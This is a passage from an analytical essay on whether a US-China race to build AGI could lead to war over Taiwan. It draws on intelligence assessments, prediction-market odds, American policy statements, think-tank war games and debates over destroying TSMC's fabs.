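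The AI 2027 website remained accessible in China without special software, although one of its endings includes a coup against the Communist Party. The blog post suggests this could mean AGI competition was not yet a national security priority in Beijing. A simpler explanation, which the post also gives, is that Chinese censors concentrate on material that might mobilize large numbers of people, and this site had a small audience. The post leaves open whether writers, editors or officials removed the Chinese parts of the story. All of the coverage dates from April 2025, and senior officials could have read the English original or had a private briefing. The coverage shows that the race narrative had not become an official theme in China that spring, but it is weak evidence of anything more.

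The paper suggests watching for three signs that Beijing has come to see AGI as a critical security issue: more consistent blocking of foreign forecasts, tighter control of domestic discussion and an official line on China's AI ambitions. These steps would be easier to observe than Xi's opinions, though a government could also take them simply because it disliked stories about its own overthrow.

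### Evidence about a war over Taiwan

There is much more evidence about whether China will attack Taiwan for any reason than about whether AI would be the reason. The most authoritative recent judgment is the American intelligence assessment of March 2026, which found no current plan to invade in 2027. In passages quoted by The Washington Times (2026), the agencies say China threatens force to compel unification and to counter what Beijing sees as an American attempt to use Taiwan to hold back China's rise. The second purpose could easily extend to AI if Chinese leaders decided that America was using Taiwan's chips to hold them back.

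The agencies also warned that a conflict could cut American access to critical chips and disrupt technology supply chains even if the United States stayed out (Taipei Times, 2026). This warning is not evidence that China would start a war to cause those effects.

The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) points out that the assessment's unclassified version does not explain its reasoning and appeared while Trump was taking a more conciliatory tone toward China. Outsiders therefore cannot easily rule out political influence. A reviewer in The National Interest (2026) complained that the assessment is vague about what kind of Taiwan crisis is most likely. This is a real gap, because a finding about invasion plans does not rule out a quarantine or blockade. China's foreign ministry also objected, repeating that Taiwan is an internal affair and telling Washington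 to stop exaggerating the Chinese threat, according to AFP's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, US intel report* (2026).

The agencies described the Chinese military's progress toward being able to invade as steady but uneven, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick mention corruption scandals and a lack of combat experience. Removing corrupt officers may eventually produce a better military, but in the meantime it disrupts the chain of command that would run the largest amphibious landing in decades. It may also make the remaining generals afraid to give Xi bad news, which could lead him to overrate his chances. On balance, these problems probably make an invasion less likely in the next year or two, whatever the motive.

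Forecasters give higher odds of an invasion than the official assessment might suggest. Manifold puts the chance at 22 percent by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030. If China hasn't invaded by the start of 2028, that works out to about a 19 percent chance that it will in the following two years (15 ÷ 78), or about 10 percent a year. Part of the period covered by the 22 percent figure has already passed without an invasion, so the remaining risk for 2027 should be lower. The risk of a blockade or quarantine would be additional.

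A prediction market on whether China will invade Taiwan covers an invasion for any reason. A forecaster could put the risk at 10 percent a year because of Xi's age, Taiwanese politics and the military balance, without having any opinion about AGI. The landing barges and naval exercises that worry analysts show what China may soon be able to do, but they would be equally useful whether or not fear of losing the AI race motivated the attack.

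Evidence for the AI motive would look different. Chinese diplomats might demand limits on American AI research and tie them to Taiwan, as the Chinese president does in the "Arms race" scenario. Chinese companies might stockpile foreign chips and memory faster than they could use them because they expected to lose the supply. Military planners might give up on capturing the fabs intact and prepare to destroy them. China did stockpile foreign memory before American controls took effect in 2024, but the controls are enough to explain that.

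## How the United States would respond and how far the fighting would spread

Whether Beijing attacks also depends on how it expects the United States to respond, but race narratives mostly skip that question. Aschenbrenner never says whether American forces would defend Taiwan, and in *AI 2027* China never tests whether they would. In reality, the American government deliberately leaves the question open.

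### American policy in late 2026

On May 15, 2026, a reporter asked President Trump, who was flying home from a summit in Beijing, whether the United States would defend Taiwan. Trump replied that he was the only person who knew. He said Xi had asked him the same question that day and that he had answered, "I don't talk about that." He also said that a war "9,500 miles away" was the last thing the country needed. Senate Democrats published a transcript of the conversation as *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026).

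The Durango Herald pointed out that his refusal to answer is consistent with strategic ambiguity. Joe Biden had been less careful as president, saying several times that the United States would defend Taiwan, according to Axios.

Trump's officials have said all year that U.S. policy on Taiwan has not changed. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress this in June, as Madhani and Price (2026) report in *Trump keeps the door open to a call with Taiwan's president*. Later that month the diplomat Michael DeSombre said Trump backed the Six Assurances, a set of nonbinding principles from 1982, but gave no date for the next arms sale, according to Sim (2026) in *Trump backs ‘Six Assurances’ to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline*. After Xi visited the White House in September, David Perdue, the American ambassador in Beijing, also said the policy was unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S.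 Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks* (2026). He included the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 in that statement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taipei official*. The act provides for arms sales to Taiwan but does not commit the United States to fight.

Trump has departed from past practice on arms sales to Taiwan. Under the Six Assurances, Washington has not agreed to consult Beijing about them, but Trump said he had discussed them with Xi "in great detail" and has called them a "negotiating chip". Craig Singleton, a China expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Madhani and Price that the real test was whether and when a pending $14 billion package would go ahead. Congress had approved the package in January. It was still waiting for Trump's approval on November 19, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026).

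Trump and Xi met again that day in Shenzhen. China's state news agency reported that Trump said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). American officials have used that wording for years, but Beijing would prefer "opposes", which would be a concession.

A Chinese planner would probably conclude from this that American intervention has become somewhat less likely but can't be ruled out. The same administration announced a record $11.1 billion arms sale to Taiwan in December 2025.

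### Six possible responses

Axios lists military options ranging from sending arms and intelligence, as in Ukraine, to deploying thousands of American troops. A president could also bargain, do nothing, or target the chip industry.

| American response | Narratives that include it | Narratives that leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a quarantine | The hopeful 2028 scenario, with sanctions only | *Situational Awareness*, *AI 2027* |
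| Escort merchant ships | None | All |
| Fight an invasion | "Arms race" | *Situational Awareness*, *AI 2027*; in Yitz's story Washington stays out |
| Bargain over chips or AI | "Arms race" (blockade ending), *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* | *Situational Awareness*, whose proposed deal omits Taiwan |
| Destroy or disable the fabs | "Arms race" leaves the culprit open; Aschenbrenner mentions a remote shut-off; Taiwanese engineers do it in Yitz's story | *AI 2027* |
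| Strike Chinese fabs or data centers | "Arms race" (data centers); *AI 2027* has plans but no strike | Yitz's story |

### Breaking a quarantine or living with it

In a *Foreign Affairs* essay that the newsletter Doomberg quotes in *Flipping the Script* (2026), Eyck Freymann imagines a quarantine in which China tightens its control of traffic to and from Taiwan in small steps, none of which looks like a reason for war. AI chips keep reaching American customers, so a US president who wants to stop China has to be the one who escalates. Freymann argues that if the president accepts the new arrangement, Taiwan will lose its ability to resist, and Beijing will be able to cut off the chips whenever it likes.

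If American warships escorted merchant ships, Beijing would have to decide whether its crews should confront the warships or let the merchant ships through. Natural gas tankers would need escorts most. Finished chips are light enough to leave by air, but the fabs can't run without electricity, and Taiwan stores little of the gas used to generate it.

*If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a German Marshall Fund study of what an attack would cost China, considers two hypothetical conflicts. In one, the Chinese military tries to quarantine Taiwan's main ports, and American warships escort commercial vessels through without incident. Dozens of Chinese and Taiwanese service members die in clashes, and after several weeks both sides agree to back down. The study's editor, Bonnie Glaser, gave the contributors this scenario to help them compare costs, so its outcome is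 not evidence that escorts would work.

Logan Wright and Charlie Vest, who wrote the economic chapter, give a reason to think China would want such a crisis to end quickly. Exports are about 20 percent of China's GDP, twice the American share. Beijing has to frighten Taiwan by appearing willing to escalate, while showing enough readiness to return to normal to keep its foreign customers. Wright and Vest expect the economic damage to stay modest until investors see war as likely, and then to rise sharply. They cite an estimate that a limited conflict would cost at least $2 trillion to $3 trillion.

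In their view, this pressure would work only if Beijing wanted something limited. A government that chose a major war would already have decided that the economic damage was secondary. Chinese leaders who thought they were about to lose the AI race for good might make that judgment from the start, and escorts would then be much less likely to make them back down.

CSIS has studied blockades in more detail, running 26 war games that Cancian and Heginbotham describe in *Lights Out?*. Speakers at the launch event, published as CSIS's *Report Launch*, described a blockade that begins with China's coast guard and maritime militia boarding and seizing merchant ships. The games showed that China could do serious harm, especially to Taiwan's energy supply, but also that any blockade creates pressure to escalate that is hard to contain and could lead to a large war. Glaser's outcome, in which escorts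 proceed "without incident", therefore seems lucky.

Allies might not agree on how to respond. *Deterrence Failure in a Cross-Strait Conflict* (Boyd, Gady and Nouwens, 2023) describes a workshop that the International Institute for Strategic Studies held on three imaginary attacks. In the scenario for 2027, a Chinese aircraft carrier explodes and sinks off Taiwan. Nobody knows why, but rumors on Chinese social media blame Taiwan, and Xi orders a blockade because he fears looking weak. Participants expected Washington and Tokyo either to reach a quick agreement with Beijing or to break the blockade by force. They were less sure that other allies would join, and thought a Western coalition might break up if Taiwan seemed to be at fault. None of the race narratives has a crisis that starts by accident like this, although an AI race would give both governments more reason to assume the worst.

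### Bargaining over chips

A president who didn't want to fight could offer China concessions instead. By Trump's account, he and Xi discussed arms for Taiwan, Nvidia's H200 chips and "guardrails" for AI at their May summit. There is no sign that he traded one for another. But he already treats arms sales as negotiable, which makes a deal where China calls off a blockade in return for looser export controls one of the more believable American responses in the narratives.

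China may want the chips less than the writers assume, though. Trump told reporters that China needed the H200 but had chosen not to buy it because it wanted to develop its own chips. If Beijing means to become self-sufficient in chips, it might instead ask for limits on American AI research, as it does in "Arms race". Washington would find those limits much harder to grant.

### Fighting an invasion

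The standard public study of an invasion is still *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), by Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham. They designed a war game for CSIS about a Chinese landing in 2026 and ran it 24 times. Where they could, they based the rules on past campaigns and weapons data. For example, they used Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands to estimate how fast China could land troops. Three runs used the assumptions they considered most likely, and the other 21 changed one or more of them. Most runs covered about three weeks of fighting.

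In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion. Under the most likely assumptions, two of the three runs ended in decisive Chinese defeats, and the troops ashore ran out of supplies within ten days. In the other run, China captured the port of Tainan, but American air strikes kept China from using it, and the Chinese position was untenable after three weeks. China lost at least 90 percent of its amphibious fleet every time.

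The winners also suffered heavy losses. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large warships. It and its allies lost hundreds of aircraft, nine out of ten of them on the ground. In three weeks, the United States took about half as many casualties as it did in twenty years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan. Taiwan survived, but with a damaged economy and no electricity or basic services.

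Cancian and colleagues found that a successful defense of Taiwan depended on four conditions. Taiwan had to resist, the United States had to join the fighting within days, Japan had to let American forces use their bases there, and the Americans needed enough long-range anti-ship missiles. The missiles may be the weakest point. The war game's main runs assumed that one plentiful American missile could hit ships at sea, though the game's designers considered this highly uncertain, and the Iran war has since drawn down military stockpiles.

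These findings suggest that the United States would struggle to help Taiwan the way it helped Ukraine. China could cut the island off for weeks or months, so Taiwan would have to fight with whatever it had on the first day. "Arms race" fits this finding well because its American drones are already in warehouses. *AI 2027* fits it less well because both countries move forces toward Taiwan just to look serious. Cancian and colleagues warn that forces sent forward during a crisis make tempting targets, and that putting American troops on Taiwan could give China an excuse for war.

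Greitens and colleagues make similar assumptions for their larger conflict, in which China gives up after several months and about 100,000 losses. Taiwan suffers about 50,000 military and 50,000 civilian casualties, and the United States loses 5,000 service members and 1,000 civilians. The editor again chose these numbers in advance. Glaser doesn't claim that such losses would deter Xi, who might underestimate them or decide that doing nothing would be worse for him.

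### Why the war games say little about the AI race

The CSIS invasion game makes many assumptions about politics, forces, weapons and bases, but has no rule for AI research or the value of chips. American forces enter automatically in the main runs, so the players never decide whether defending TSMC is worth losing two aircraft carriers. The game counts a run as a success if Taiwan keeps its autonomy, whatever happens to the economy. That kind of success could be almost as bad as a defeat for an AI company, because the fabs would have no power even if no missile had hit them.

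Technology was one of three main variables in the workshop that Boyd and colleagues organized. In the 2027 scenario, that mostly meant weapons such as hypersonic missiles, drones and cyber capabilities, rather than a race to build AGI. Greitens and colleagues assess the harm China would suffer to its economy, armed forces, social stability and foreign relations. They don't treat its possible gains or losses in the AI race as a separate category.

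The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, did build a game around chips. It opens with three Taiwanese fabs suddenly stopping production and people asking whether Beijing hacked them, according to *How the Computer Chip Shortage Could Incite a U.S. Conflict With China* (Barnes, 2022). The game's model of the industry tracks output, demand and chip companies' financial health, and gives extra weight to ASML's machines and Japan's specialty chemicals (CNAS, 2022). But the game predates ChatGPT, and the products at stake were phones, cars and military equipment.

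A future CSIS wargame could usefully test whether the American team fights differently when its stock of AI chips stops growing on the first day.

### Destroying the fabs on purpose

The best-known proposal for destroying Taiwan's fabs is "Broken Nest", a 2021 article by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*. They doubted that the prospect of American intervention would keep deterring China, and suggested that Taiwan could instead threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. Chinese industry would lose its most important chip supplier, and Beijing would be left with a ruined and expensive island. McKinney and Harris wanted the destruction to look automatic, so that Chinese leaders couldn't hope Taiwan would back down.

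Some American politicians have talked about the United States destroying Taiwan's chip factories itself. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Trump, said in 2023 that the United States and its allies would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands. That same year, Congressman Seth Moulton mentioned blowing up TSMC as one of the ideas people were discussing. Neither was speaking for the government. Taiwan's defense minister replied to Moulton that Taiwan's forces would not tolerate anyone bombing the island's facilities.

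Blowing up TSMC's factories may be unnecessary. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced chipmaking machines. In 2022, Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, dismissed talk of destroying TSMC because the company couldn't make advanced chips without foreign equipment and materials.

If Chen is right, destroying the fabs would deprive China of little it could have used. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) similarly calls captured fabs "a hollow prize". It considers the silicon shield a weak deterrent because Beijing might accept enormous economic losses if it thought it would otherwise lose the chance of unification. On this view, Broken Nest would fail against the leader it is most important to deter. Defense Priorities favors a restrained foreign policy, but its reasoning about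 the fabs doesn't depend on that.

The threat has also weakened since 2021 because export controls now let Chinese companies buy far less from TSMC. If China attacked to deprive American AI companies of chips, Taiwan would be threatening to do what China wanted. The threat might also discourage Taiwan's people from fighting, and every American plan depends on their resistance.

Washington's decision about whether to destroy the fabs would depend heavily on who was winning. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has a 50 percent chance of driving China off the island, and that China would have a 10 percent chance of being able to run the fabs if it won. If the fabs survive, the United States has a 50 percent chance of keeping its supplier, and China has a 5 percent chance of gaining one. Destroying the fabs then makes sense only if a working TSMC in Chinese hands would hurt the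 United States more than ten times as much as one in friendly hands would help it. But if the chance of driving China off fell to 5 percent, China's chance of gaining working fabs would rise to 9.5 percent, nearly twice the American chance of keeping them, and destruction would look reasonable.

A sensible president would therefore wait until the island was almost lost, and a remote switch would let him wait without sending saboteurs into a battle. The automatic destruction that McKinney and Harris want would rule out waiting. It would also need a clear trigger, which China might never provide if it took over gradually. Freymann argues that Washington could destroy or disable the plants at any time, but that doing so during a soft blockade would bring about the loss the United States feared, set off a financial panic and antagonize the whole world.

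Doomberg thinks Freymann underrates Chinese AI. It expects China to wait until it no longer needs TSMC and then use the company's fabs as leverage over Washington. Huawei still makes far too few chips for China to do without TSMC, but if Doomberg is right, a threat to destroy the fabs would mainly frighten Americans.

### How a war could reach the data centers

In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon prepares strikes on Chinese data centers, and in "Arms race" both countries carry out such strikes. Real planners would have good reasons to hesitate. The CSIS game allowed American strikes on the Chinese mainland in its main runs, but Cancian and colleagues advise planners not to count on them, because the president might refuse to take such a risk with a nuclear power. They also advise against flying bombers over the mainland, because Chinese air defenses are strong, hitting targets there takes a long time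 to affect the battle, and the bombers are needed more urgently around Taiwan. Strikes on chip factories and AI data centers would be especially slow to affect the battle, because they wouldn't sink any landing ships.

That could change if armies came to depend on AI during the fighting. A data center that helps choose missile targets is a military target, even if it uses most of its chips to answer customers' questions. In "Arms race", China strikes American data centers for this reason.

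Geography gives the United States an advantage in the exchange. American aircraft and submarines can threaten China from nearby, while China has few conventional weapons that can reach data centers in Texas. Long-range missiles could reach them, but Americans wouldn't know as the missiles approached whether they carried nuclear warheads. To catch up in compute, China would also need to destroy a larger share of American AI chips than it lost of its own. If each country lost half of its chips, the American lead would still be about 7 to 1.

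Hacking the power supply would be easier, and both countries may have prepared for it. When a reporter asked Trump about Chinese code in American infrastructure, he said it was "very possible" and added, "we're doing things to them." In the CSIS game, an American cyberattack could cut power to some Chinese ports and reduce the flow of troops by 20 percent for one turn, but it couldn't black out all of eastern China. By that standard, the month-long delay that an American cyberattack causes in "Arms race" is plausible, but a cyberattack that ended a rival's AI program would not be.

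A war over Taiwan could turn nuclear even if nobody attacks a data center. American strikes on missile bases or command posts could look to Beijing like the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear arsenal. The reporter questioning Trump, citing the Pentagon, said China had 600 warheads and was on its way to 1,500. A larger arsenal should make Beijing less afraid of losing it in a surprise attack, but could also make Chinese leaders more willing to risk a conventional war. Boyd and colleagues assume in their scenarios that Beijing thinks even a large conventional war could stay conventional. Even if they are right about what Beijing thinks, Beijing could be mistaken.

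### Whether an AI lead would encourage restraint

A country that expects its AI lead to grow has a reason to put off a fight. Based on current compute figures, American AI companies could get by for some months on the chips they already have, so a president who cared mainly about AI could try sanctions and diplomacy first. But the military timetable is much shorter. The CSIS designers tested a version in which Washington spends a week on diplomacy, then declares a no-fly zone and enters combat only on the fourteenth day, and they conclude that such delays make the defense harder and bloodier. A president who waited because he expected the American AI lead to grow could therefore lose Taiwan.

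Expecting a lead in AI could also make an American leader reckless, like the President in *AI 2027*, who keeps racing to build AI despite Chinese threats. If he expected AI to provide near-perfect missile defenses within a year, he might take Chinese nuclear threats less seriously than he should, even before he had those defenses.

The same expectation would make it harder for China to stop fighting. Glaser imagines a small conflict that ends because both sides agree to de-escalate. A Chinese leader who believed that America would be far stronger in a year might think a ceasefire would give America time to finish building superintelligence. He would want a peace agreement to include limits on American AI.

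Specialists can write a plausible war scenario with either country ahead in technology. In the institute's scenario for 2032, the United States has a clear technological lead and China invades anyway. In its scenario for 2037, China has the lead and attacks with missiles and aircraft, partly because the United States may not intervene. Boyd and colleagues assumed an attack in both cases, so the scenarios can't show which country's lead is more dangerous.
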